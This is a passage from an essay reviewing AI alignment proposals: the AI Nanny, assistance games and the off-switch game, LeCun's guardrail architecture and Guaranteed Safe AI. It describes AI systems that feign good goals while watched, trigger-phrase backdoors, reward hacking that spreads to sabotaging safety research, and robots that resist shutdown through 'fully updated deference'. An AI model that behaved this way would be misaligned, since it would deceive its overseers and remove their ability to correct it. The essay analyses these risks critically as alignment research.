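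- avoid changing its goals or rapidly changing its intelligence;
- help abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of basic goods;
- prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to do its job;
- avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them beforehand;
- take seriously any thoughtful suggestion that it has misunderstood its goals;
- hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

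Goertzel argued that people can't realistically halt technology, that technology lets smaller and smaller groups do greater damage, and that governments will become less able to keep watch. He didn't want a permanent halt either. His remaining premise was that a Nanny would be much easier to build than an AGI that could safely transform the world. In his 2012 journal article *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, he also considered a Nanny that would prevent runaway superintelligence forever.

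The premise about difficulty is the weakest. According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI. Goertzel answered that the hardest problem is preserving goals through radical self-modification, which the Nanny would avoid. That does make the task easier, but the Nanny's makers would still have to specify what counts as a threat, and what a majority would oppose, for a machine that nobody could overpower.

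Goertzel admitted that the Nanny might misinterpret even its instruction to listen. He also imagined someone discovering a fatal flaw just after the Nanny had started work, and offered only "Oops" in reply.

He also argued that Omohundro's convergent drives apply mainly to AIs competing with rivals of similar power, and so not to a Nanny without rivals. I don't find this convincing, because an AI without competitors would still have reasons to gather resources and stay in existence. The handover would be especially dangerous, since anyone developing the Nanny's successor would be working on technology that could threaten the Nanny.

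### Good behaviour with the wrong goals

Sotala and Yampolskiy object to relying on upbringing mainly because the values a mind will adopt depend on its architecture. Even people don't absorb whatever values their teachers choose. Most cult members eventually leave, and some researchers have found that therapy can make psychopaths more dangerous by improving their social skills, although others are more hopeful. An AGI might differ from its teachers much more than people differ from each other.

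An AGI might also understand the words of a lesson differently than its teachers do. In an example that Sotala and Yampolskiy take from Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, an AGI learns that it may painlessly kill someone who would die within a microsecond anyway, if this achieves some other good. This seemingly harmless rule becomes dangerous if the AGI redefines its units of time so that millennia count as seconds.

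Sotala and Yampolskiy also share Yudkowsky's worry that an AGI with bad goals could pretend to have good ones. While the teacher is watching, a character that shares food for praise looks just like one that cares whether others eat. The teacher can test this by leaving the room, but the test works only if the character believes nobody is watching.

Goertzel and Pitt accept that architecture matters, so their first proposal is to build a mind that can learn ethics. They also have a partial answer to deception, which is that OpenCog stores some of its knowledge explicitly, so other AGIs could inspect it. Goertzel and Pitt planned a translation system called Psynese to help with this. But each system would learn its own concepts, which might not translate simply, and a system's behaviour can depart from its explicit goals. Wang answers more generally that no method can guarantee safety, so people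 should use their best judgment and keep learning.

Goertzel's *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong* (2025), a response to Yudkowsky and Soares, returns to his earlier argument that people shape an AGI's values by how they build and raise it.

### What language models learn from a narrow lesson

OpenCog and NARS are too limited to settle this dispute. Better evidence comes from large language models, which developers also teach with examples and feedback. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant supplying insecure code without warning the user. Although the examples contained nothing about ethics, the model then gave harmful advice and said that AI should enslave humans. It gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on a small set of selected questions, and about 6% of the time on a broader set the researchers had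 fixed beforehand.

In one variation, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class. The broader misbehaviour did not appear, so the code alone wasn't responsible. In another, the training examples contained insecure code only after a trigger phrase. The model misbehaved when the phrase was present and otherwise seemed normal, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have missed the problem.

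Later work made the effect harder to dismiss as a quirk of training on code. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips, and found it even in very small models. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, found that a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also became more likely to sabotage safety research. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved in tasks where it acted on its own. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable largely prevented the wider misbehaviour, although the model still cheated.

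OpenAI researchers reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that a few hundred examples of good behaviour could largely reverse the effect.

The percentages are not evidence about OpenCog or NARS. Fine-tuning changes numbers that affect everything a language model does, and the model has already learned from human writing that people who secretly plant security flaws tend to be malicious. A lesson in NARS adds particular beliefs and goals to a system with no such background. The more general findings are more likely to apply, because they concern what any learner that generalises can pick up from a set of examples. The same examples had different effects depending on the reason given for them, which supports Goertzel and Pitt's advice to explain praise and blame. And as Sotala and Yampolskiy feared, a model that behaved well in one setting behaved badly in another.

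## Russell's assistance games

Goertzel and Wang want people to teach an AGI its values and then rely on what it has learned. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wants a machine that goes on treating its picture of human values as incomplete. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), he argued that AI researchers have been building machines to pursue fixed objectives, which is dangerous because people can't state their objectives correctly. He offered developers three principles instead:

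1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine starts out uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

"Preferences" covers everything a person might care about, however far in the future, and "behaviour" includes any choice between options. Russell wants the machine to give at least a small probability to every logically possible preference, so that it does not rule out the true ones at the start. This applies the assumption of prior support to values. Yudkowsky had already treated goals as hypotheses in 2001, but Russell's group formalized the idea as a mathematical game.

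### One reward, known to one player

The game grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches someone act and infers what reward the person is pursuing. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out two flaws in using this method directly. A robot that watches people make coffee every morning might conclude that coffee is good and try to get some for itself. And a person who makes coffee efficiently is a poor teacher, because the robot never sees where the spare coffee is or what happens if the pot stays on the heat.

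They therefore define a game, now usually called an assistance game, in which a human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward. Together they try to maximize

$$E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\Big]$$

Here *s* is the state of the world, *aᴴ* and *aᴿ* are the human's and the robot's actions, and γ is a discount that can make later rewards count for less. The parameter θ describes what the human wants. She knows θ, but the robot has only a probability distribution over its possible values, which it updates as it watches her. The robot can't gain by replacing θ with something easier to satisfy, since its reward depends on the real θ.

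Suppose a human and a robot make office supplies. The human goes first and can make two items, and the robot can then make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ. If θ is 0.49, she slightly prefers staples, and if she were working alone she would make two of them, for a reward of 1.02. But the robot would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, she loses 0.02, but the robot concludes that she likes the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Because they share the reward, both benefit when she chooses items that teach the robot her preferences and the robot learns from her choice.

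Such games are hard to solve. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that solving one reduces to a single-agent planning problem with hidden information, in which the robot needs to track only the state of the world and its beliefs about θ. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) cut the computation by an exponential factor, but its method could still solve only small games.

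### The off-switch game

Instrumental convergence gives a robot with a fixed goal a reason to disable its off switch. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, ask whether uncertainty about the goal removes that reason. Their robot is considering an action whose value to the human is *U*, which the robot doesn't know. It has three options:

| Option | Expected value |
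|---|---|
| Act at once, bypassing the human | *E*[*U*] |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Propose the action and let her decide | *E*[max(*U*, 0)] |

The last line assumes that she judges correctly, letting the robot go ahead if *U* is positive and switching it off if *U* is negative. She then turns every negative outcome into a zero. Since max(*U*, 0) is never smaller than *U* or 0, its average can't be smaller than either of the other two values:

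$$E[\max(U,0)] \;\ge\; \max(E[U],\,0)$$

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. Deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so the robot leaves its off switch alone. As long as it gives some probability to both good and bad outcomes, deferring is strictly better than the alternatives.

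The robot defers to her because her decision is evidence about *U*, not because it has a separate rule to obey. If she pressed the switch at random, the press would provide no information about *U*, and the robot would have no reason to allow it.

Now suppose that she makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, and that the robot is 95% sure the action is worth +10. Acting at once is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5. If the robot defers, she allows a good action nine times in ten and a bad one once in ten:

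$$0.95 \times 0.9 \times 10 \;-\; 0.05 \times 0.1 \times 20 \;=\; 8.45$$

With these payoffs and this error rate, the robot stops deferring once its confidence passes 18/19, or about 94.7%. People would sometimes want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler a big red off switch. But a robot that is confidently wrong follows the same reasoning as the car.

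They also derive a general formula for a robot whose beliefs about *U* form a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If π(*U*) is the probability that the human allows an action worth *U*, and π′ is how steeply that probability rises with *U*, the advantage of deferring is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, E[\pi'(U)] \;-\; |\mu|\,P(\text{she overrules the robot's best guess})$$

The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the human's decisions follow her interests. The second is the loss from overruling the robot if her decisions were unrelated to *U*.

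Designers can't simply make σ, the robot's uncertainty, very large, because a robot that is more uncertain than its evidence justifies is less useful. The loss is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from.

### When the robot has private information

In the original game, the human knows exactly what the action is worth to her. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), Garber and colleagues drop this assumption and find that a robot may avoid shutdown even when assisting a perfectly rational person.

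An invented example shows why. A robot is about to spray a field. It knows whether its tank holds a mild or a strong pesticide, and the farmer knows whether children are playing nearby, but neither can tell the other. The two pesticides are equally likely, and there is an independent 50% chance that children are nearby. Spraying is worth +10 with either pesticide if there are no children. If there are children, it is worth +2 with the mild pesticide and −20 with the strong one.

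If the robot asks the farmer, she stops it whenever children are nearby, because the tank may hold the strong pesticide. Asking is therefore worth 5 with either pesticide, while spraying at once is worth 6 with the mild one and −5 with the strong one. The best joint plan is for the robot to spray without asking when the pesticide is mild and to ask when it is strong.

No one is worse off under this plan if the robot is right about the tank. But the farmer can't tell from the robot's behavior whether it is ignoring her for a good reason or because it is mistaken.

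More communication never lowers the best expected payoff, and a robot that could name the pesticide would have no reason to bypass her. But Garber and colleagues also find that allowing limited communication can make the robot defer less, so designers can't assume that improving communication will always increase deference.

### Mistakes in the robot's own design

The off-switch result assumes that the programmers gave the robot a sound way of reasoning about what people want. Under that assumption, the robot seems to be corrigible without any special rule.

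*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a programmer's mistake can lead a robot to ignore human instructions. In its example, θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A safe action is worth 1, and a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, which is either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a programmer has got a sign wrong, so the robot calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. Both are greater than 1, so the robot chooses the risky action whatever θ is. The human's instructions give it information only about θ, so it ignores them.

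The error coincides with θ = 1 in 5% of cases, and each of those cases loses 50. Even if every other case gained the maximum of 2, the average would be 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 50 = −0.6. An off switch that the robot can ignore doesn't improve this average.

Suppose the robot has a hard-coded rule to stop on command. The human first orders the safe action. A working robot follows the order and earns 1. A faulty one starts on the risky action, so she orders it to shut down, and the outcome is 0. The average outcome is 0.9.

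A faulty robot that knows about the rule may avoid any situation in which she can give the order to shut down. If its designers offer a large reward for shutting down, even a working robot will shut down instead of doing its job. They could instead make the reward exactly equal to what the robot would have received by continuing. In Carey's example, this works if avoiding the switch leaves the robot worse off, but fails if the robot benefits even slightly from avoiding it, perhaps because it can use the switch's parts for something else.

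Russell's broad prior over preferences doesn't solve this problem, because the mistake is in the formula that turns θ into reward. The robot would also have to consider that its programmers may have written the formula wrongly. Carey argues that no real system can reason in this way about everything that might matter. He wants a small shutdown module, simple enough for people to verify, that works even if the rest of the program is badly wrong. He thinks an assistance game could include this module, but he objects to relying on uncertainty alone.

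### Fully updated deference

Yudkowsky's objection applies even if the program has no bugs. In the off-switch game, the robot learns about *U* only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide. The LessWrong page *updated deference* argues that a sufficiently intelligent robot would do this.

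Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an essay with replies from Russell and Yudkowsky, explains the argument with a robot that thinks people are equally likely to want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. The robot scores 100 if it fills the world with the right product and 0 if it picks a wrong one. If it lets people switch it off, it expects them to pursue the right product themselves, for a score of 60.

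| Option | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Guess, or make an equal mixture | 33 |
| Accept shutdown | 60 |
| Resist shutdown, find out which product people want, then make it | Nearly 100 |

Without the last option, the robot would accept shutdown even though it considers people less competent than itself. When that option is available, the robot resists shutdown even before it is certain of the answer, because it can foresee that it will learn the answer later.

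If one of the three theories is correct, resisting shutdown may do no harm, since the robot will end up doing what people want. But if all three are wrong, the robot will ask people for their favourite colour, hear "red", and fill the world with red paperclips, resisting shutdown when people most need to switch it off.

Designers might try to prevent this by making the robot believe it can't learn its true goal by watching people. But if people's behaviour doesn't reveal the goal, the robot has no reason to think people would pursue that goal better than it could. If the uncertainty can't be resolved at all, the robot will eventually average the possible goals and pursue the result as a fixed goal. The robot would also resist any change to its rule for learning from people, just as Yudkowsky's traffic system resisted changes to its speed rule.

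Russell replied that the paperclip robot breaks his second principle, because it gives zero probability to every preference except three. A robot that starts from a weak prior would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. He also pointed out that observing is an action people might object to, for example if the robot is blocking a railway line. Unless the robot is certain that observing is harmless, it should propose observing too and let people switch it off.

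Yudkowsky answered that a robot stops learning when it expects that no further evidence is worth gathering, which can happen long before it is certain about human values. He believes that with any learning rule people currently know how to write, the robot's average estimate of those values would still be far from the truth when it stopped learning, and that acting on this estimate would destroy everything people value.

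Russell also defended learning values against the complaint that it only moves the problem up a level, since someone still has to write the learning rule correctly. He replied that working out the square root of a trillion-digit number in one's head is hopeless, but writing a correct algorithm for square roots is real progress. Yudkowsky agreed that a learning rule is probably much simpler than the values themselves. Someone who found the right rule could build a machine that acts well on its own, but it still wouldn't let people switch it off.

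Finally, Russell argued that if the robot's goal were only 0.1% off, people would still get at least 99.9% of the utility they could have had, which is probably far more than they would achieve unaided. This is right if the 0.1% measures lost utility, but if it measures the share of human values missing from the robot's description, the loss could be much greater, because the missing part might be something like liberty.

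Russell's reply about priors resolves the three-theory example but not the general question, because a robot can consider every possible preference and still reach the wrong conclusion if it misunderstands how people's behaviour reflects what they want.

### Reading people correctly

A man who keeps smoking may prefer smoking to good health, or he may want to stop but fail every day. His behaviour fits both explanations, so the robot needs a theory of how people make mistakes. Astral Codex Ten adds that people may not have utility functions at all, which is similar to Goertzel's point that most people are inconsistent.

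The theory matters even when the human makes no mistakes. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a human and a robot taking turns adding blocks to a small structure. Two blocks are already stacked, and each player will add one more. Shape A needs both remaining blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The human wants A, but the robot starts 80% sure that she wants B.

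If she puts her block at the side, a robot using standard inference reasons that she would always do this if she wanted A, and half the time if she wanted B:

$$P(A \mid \text{side}) = \frac{0.2 \times 1}{0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.5} = \frac{1}{3}$$

The robot still thinks B is more likely, so it puts its own block on top and completes B. If she puts her block on top instead, the robot becomes sure that she wants B and completes it with a block at the side. Nothing she can do will get her shape A. The same thing happens whenever the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of B.

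Lazarski and Fernández Fisac fix this by having the robot treat her move as a deliberate signal. If she had wanted B, she would have done better to put her block on top, because that would have left no doubt. So a block at the side must mean A, and the robot responds correctly however sure it was of B beforehand. They prove that this works in a single step if every goal has its own signalling moves, signalling carries no penalty and the human is close to perfectly rational.

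Other researchers have worried that such robots depend more heavily on people trying to teach them. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that such a robot at least responds more strongly to what people do, which gives people more control over the outcome. But people who aren't trying to teach the robot may still send it the wrong signal.

The standard game also has only one human. Suppose a plan would benefit Carla by 10 and harm Ben by 4, and the robot counts them equally, for a total of 6. If Ben holds the off switch, he will stop the plan. The robot can infer from his decision that the plan is bad for him, but not that the total is negative, so it has a reason to go ahead anyway. If Carla holds the switch, she will allow the plan even if it harms Ben by 20. The off-switch theorem requires a human whose decisions track the quantity the robot is maximizing, and when people disagree there may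 be no such person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a robot that serves a group with competing objectives as an interesting extension, but do not develop it. Russell's principles don't include a rule for weighing one person's preferences against another's.

### AssistanceZero

Earlier experiments with assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. It takes place in a version of the block-building game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions. The human player has a particular house in mind, and the assistant must help build it without seeing the plan. Both players receive +1 for each correct block they place or remove and −1 for each incorrect one.

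A standard reinforcement-learning method did badly because most of the assistant's guesses early in training were wrong and lowered its score, so it learned to do almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. A neural network predicts the rewards and what the human will do next, and a search procedure adapted from the game-playing program AlphaZero uses these predictions to plan.

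The researchers tested the assistants on 1,000 rounds with houses they had not seen in training, alongside a simulated human modelled on real players.

| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best standard method | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

AssistanceZero also significantly reduced the number of actions needed by real people, who rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human assistant. It learned from corrections. In one case, when a player removed a single block from walls it had built too high, it inferred the right height and removed the other extra blocks.

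These results weaken the objection that assistance games are too hard to compute for anything but toy problems. They provide little evidence about shutdown, because the assistant had no off switch to disable. The researchers also had the plans for the houses it trained on, so they could score every block exactly.

Laidlaw and colleagues propose training language models with assistance games instead of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers reward a model for responses that people rate highly. A model can earn high ratings by fooling the raters, and rating one response at a time discourages it from asking what the user meant. In an assistance game, the model's reward depends on whether the user actually gets what they wanted, so asking a clarifying question can increase the reward. For a programming task, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest the goal, which is hidden from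 the model, could be a set of tests that the finished code has to pass. Most other requests don't come with tests, so developers would need another way to score success during training, and a mistake in that score could produce a model that ignores corrections, as in Carey's example.

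## LeCun's objective-driven AI and Guaranteed Safe AI

Russell's robot avoids harming people because it has learned that they dislike harm, not because it has a list of forbidden actions, so a flaw in how it learns can remove that protection. Yann LeCun's objective-driven AI and Guaranteed Safe AI would both give a system explicit safety rules as well as a task. Before acting, the system uses a world model to predict the results of a plan and rejects the plan if it breaks a rule. LeCun expects careful engineering to make this reliable. Guaranteed Safe AI also requires a mathematical guarantee, such as a proof or a limit on the probability of harm.

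### LeCun's architecture

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on neural networks, was Meta's chief AI scientist when he published *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. LeCun (2022) called it a position paper expressing his vision rather than a technical paper in the traditional sense. It describes an agent made of several modules. Suppose the agent controls a household robot that has to carry a knife across a kitchen where a child is playing.

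- **The configurator** prepares the other modules for the task.
- **Perception** estimates the current state of the kitchen, including where the knife and the child are.
- **The world model** predicts what would follow from each sequence of actions. It can make several predictions, because the child might stay where she is or run towards the robot.
- **The intrinsic cost** is a number for the robot's immediate "discomfort", which rises if the robot damages itself or breaks a behavioural rule. The designers hard-wire this module, and training can't change it.
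- **The critic** learns to predict future intrinsic cost, so the robot can avoid a situation before anything has gone wrong.
- **Short-term memory** keeps track of states of the world and the costs that went with them.
- **The actor** proposes sequences of actions and looks for the best one.

Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* gives the agent's ultimate goal as minimizing the intrinsic cost over the long run. When LeCun presents the design as a route to safe AI, he divides the costs into those of the task and those of the guardrails, which are the safety rules. In simplified form, the agent chooses the actions *a* that minimize the total:

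$$\text{plan} = \arg\min_{a_1,\dots,a_T}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\,C_{\text{task}}(s_t) + C_{\text{guardrail}}(s_t)\,\big]$$

Here *s* is the state that the world model predicts after each action. With invented numbers, the robot might compare these two plans:

| Plan | Task cost | Guardrail cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: carry the knife straight past the child | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| B: wait until the child has left | 3 | 0 | 3 |

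The robot chooses B. But if the child is behind a cupboard door and the world model doesn't include her, the robot predicts a guardrail cost of 0 for plan A. The total cost of A falls to 1, so the robot walks past her with the knife. The rule is intact, and the robot has followed it correctly according to its predictions.

A guardrail that only adds a cost can also be outweighed by an urgent task. If waiting would let the dinner burn, raising the task cost of B to 12, the robot would choose A even though it could see the child. Designers could instead forbid any plan that breaks a guardrail, but almost every movement near a child carries some tiny risk, so an absolute ban would leave the robot standing still. Designers would have to decide how much risk to allow, and the robot would have to estimate that risk accurately.

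The design also allows the robot to act without planning. In slides for an April colloquium, LeCun (2022) called this a Mode-1 cycle, in which perception leads directly to action. Robots need quick reactions, but a robot that skips planning also skips the check against its guardrails, so its reflexes would be safe only if training had made them safe.

### Instincts for machines

In August 2025, Hinton suggested that AI companies give their models "maternal instincts" to counter the models' drive to gain more control, as Rogelberg (2025) reported in *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models*. LeCun replied on LinkedIn that this was a simplified version of his own objective-driven AI. According to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital*, he considered two guardrails essential, submission to humans and empathy, and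 compared hard-wired guardrails to animal instincts. He also wanted many simple rules. His examples in The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* include "Don't run people over" and a rule against a robot swinging its arm near people, especially if it is holding a kitchen knife.

The simple rules are much easier to write than the two essential ones. Engineers can measure the distance between an arm and a person, but a robot with empathy has to know what is good for someone, which is the problem Russell and Hibbard were trying to solve. Submission and empathy can also conflict, for example when one person orders the robot to hurt another.

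Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes a related criticism in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He accepts that the architecture might lead to a controllable and kind AI, but only if someone solves a hard technical problem centred on the intrinsic cost. This module works like innate human drives, such as the aversion to pain, and nobody knows how to write one that would make a machine kind. In the comments, Byrnes added that he didn't think LeCun's paper made any progress on alignment, since it covered the problem in only a couple of sentences.

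Hard-wiring the intrinsic cost doesn't help if it measures the wrong thing, as with the smiles in Hibbard's first proposal. If the engineers use crying to detect the child's pain, a plan that stops her from crying scores as well as one that keeps her from getting hurt. Because the cost is immutable, the robot can't learn that the engineers made a mistake.

*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to Byrnes, suggests changes to LeCun's architecture that might address Byrnes's objections. (H-JEPA is LeCun's proposed world model.) Even if those changes would work, the design LeCun published still has the gap that Byrnes identified.

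LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded AMI Labs to work on world models. In a February 2026 post quoted in *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), he continued to defend explicit objectives and rejected Bengio's proposal to build AI without goals, arguing that no system can do anything useful without an objective. The two agree that large language models are intrinsically unsafe. LeCun thinks this is because the models have no objectives and only emulate the people who wrote their training text. He wants systems that can only fulfil the goals people give them, within guardrails that they must obey "by construction".

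The phrase "by construction" overstates what the design can guarantee by itself. A correctly built planner will choose the plan with the lowest predicted cost, but the prediction may be inaccurate or the cost may measure the wrong thing.

Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that LeCun compares the safety of future AI to that of airplanes, which depends on careful engineering and regulation. Regulators require strong evidence that an airplane is safe before it carries passengers, and Guaranteed Safe AI would require comparable evidence for AI.

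### From scaffolding to proof

One source of the idea of proving AI systems safe is Omohundro's work. After describing the drives that make agents seek resources and resist shutdown, he proposed a "safe-AI scaffolding" strategy. Builders of stone arches use a wooden form to hold the stones until the arch can stand by itself. Omohundro wanted developers to begin similarly, with limited AI systems that provably stay within strict constraints, such as running only on certain hardware and using only certain resources. These systems would then help people design and check more powerful ones. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine also relies on proof, but it proves that a rewrite will increase its own utility, whereas Omohundro wanted proof that a system would respect limits set by people.

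Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Omohundro developed this idea in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). They proposed that each program carry a proof that it meets human requirements, and that hardware run only programs with such a proof. Finding a proof may take a very capable AI, but a small, simple program can check it. Similarly, finding the prime factors of 8,633 takes some work, but anyone can multiply 89 by 97 to check the answer without trusting whoever found it.

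Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, brought this proposal and several similar ones together under one name. Their 17-person team included Tegmark, Omohundro, Russell and Bengio. Each of the systems they describe comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, which depends on three components:

- **The world model** describes mathematically how the system affects the world.
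- **The safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- **The verifier** checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a certificate that others can audit.

Suppose an AI system controls a power grid, and the specification allows at most a 10 in 100,000 chance of a blackout in any week. The main danger is a severe cold snap. The designers don't know enough to give it a single probability, so their world model allows any weekly chance from 1% to 3%. (Economists call this kind of ignorance Knightian uncertainty.) The verifier proves that the controller fails in at most 0.2% of cold snaps and never causes a blackout at other times. It then uses the worst case:

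$$P(\text{blackout}) \;\le\; 0.03 \times 0.002 \;=\; \frac{6}{100{,}000}$$

The system passes. But if the climate has changed and the real chance of a cold snap is 6%, the risk could be as high as 12 in 100,000, so the grid could break its safety limit even though the proof is still valid.

Each component can provide more or less assurance. The designers might use one world model, or a set of models in case their favourite is wrong. Where feasible, Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to allow for more than could really happen. This makes the guarantee more trustworthy but harder to obtain. If the grid's designers allowed for a 10% chance of a cold snap, the worst-case risk would be 20 in 100,000, and the verifier would reject a controller that might be safe.

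A specification can be as narrow as keeping the voltage between two limits or as broad as never taking an action that might plausibly harm someone. The broad one requires formal definitions of harm and causation. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed some, but Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that neither term is easy to define in general. They suggest using several specifications, or a probability distribution over them. They also think society should ideally decide collectively how much risk to accept.

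The strongest guarantee a verifier can give is a formal proof that the system will meet its specification for every possible input. The next strongest is a reliable upper limit on the probability of a violation, as in the grid example. If neither is available, the verifier can estimate such a limit with a method that becomes more accurate with more computing power. This is the weakest of the three guarantees because the estimate may still be too low when the computation stops. No program can decide for every possible program whether it will cause harm, but the verifier doesn't have to, because it can reject anything it can't show to be safe.

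### Why testing may not be enough

Developers already test their models for dangerous behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can find faults but can't show that none remain. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, but users got around its safeguards within a day. Someone could even plant a hidden trigger, like the phrase in the insecure-code experiment, and make it almost impossible to find.

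Extensive testing can support a numerical claim. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without needing a human driver to intervene, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. This is slightly too generous, because a car with exactly that failure rate would have a 37% chance of completing the test without a failure. Supporting the claim with 95% confidence would take about three million miles without a failure. Even then, the result would hold only under similar conditions, and these might change if human drivers behaved more aggressively once they were used to self-driving cars.

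Redundancy can strengthen the evidence. If two sensors each miss a pedestrian one time in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both will miss her one time in a million. But the failures may not be independent, since fog might make both sensors fail at once. A proof that covers every input would also deal with Yudkowsky's worry that a system might feign good behaviour during testing, because the proof doesn't depend on the system behaving the same way outside the test.

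Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later helped cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. The example supports their case for theory over trial and error, but it doesn't show that such a theory is available for AI. An AI agent, unlike a bridge, can also look for ways around its designers' assumptions.

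### Can a proof cover the physical world?

A formal proof starts from exact rules and symbols, which a physical setting such as a kitchen doesn't provide. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that physics, chemistry and biology don't have complete sets of symbolic rules from which a computer could derive strong guarantees. Even if they did, he adds, it would be very hard to get accurate enough models and data about the starting conditions. Engineers have known about these limits for decades, and he finds it puzzling that leading advocates of formal verification for AI safety have mostly dismissed them.

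By his argument, a proof might establish which commands the kitchen robot's program will send to the arm, but whether the knife misses the child also depends on worn joints, a wet floor and where she is standing.

Advocates can answer that the definition of Guaranteed Safe AI already makes every guarantee relative to a world model, so the dispute is about whether people can build good enough models. In a 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, David Dalrymple argued that they can, partly because a world model doesn't have to forecast everything that will happen. It might not be able to predict the weather 15 years ahead, but it could still help prove that the chance of three hurricanes at once is below 1%. Similarly, an engineer can't predict every movement of a robot arm, but limiting the energy available to the arm also limits how hard it can hit someone.

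Dalrymple also argued that good scientific theories are relatively simple, and that existing ones hold far beyond the scales that matter for power grids and factories. With help from AI, many thousands of scientists could check a model built from these theories. A computer could check the proofs, which might be too complicated for anyone to understand, so people would need to understand only the assumptions. Neural networks could help find an answer, as long as the proof limited how far the answer could deviate from the scientific equations.

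This answers the part of Dickson's objection about laws of nature better than the part about data. The robot couldn't work out where the child is from a complete theory of physics alone. The designers could assume that she might be anywhere, but the robot might then be unable to prove that any movement was safe. They could also enclose the robot in a cage, which would make safety much easier to prove but would limit what the robot could do in a kitchen.

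Other defenders of formal methods accept many of Dickson's practical points but draw a different conclusion. They think strong guarantees will become more necessary because they expect AI to produce much more capable attackers. They also expect AI to produce much better mathematical tools, so they consider past difficulties a less reliable guide to future ones.

Biology is an especially hard case. In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a researcher at Anthropic, said that some of the proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because scientists still don't know what much of human RNA does. In his proposals for biological threats, Dalrymple tries to avoid this difficulty by verifying that an automated factory makes only protective masks, rather than proving that a genetic sequence is harmless. This is a more realistic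 target, but the masks protect only people who get them and wear them.

Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but he objects to treating it as a substitute for work on the safety of general AI, partly because systems restricted to such tasks couldn't compete with unrestricted ones. Dalrymple would keep a superintelligence in a container and give it only problems with a single correct answer. Someone who wanted a mask design, for example, might have to specify around 50 ranked criteria, including ones they didn't care about, so that only one design was best and the AI had no freedom to hide a message in it. Dalrymple estimated that tasks people could specify this precisely account for 5% to 12% of GDP, which suggests how large the restriction might be.

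### The Safeguarded AI programme

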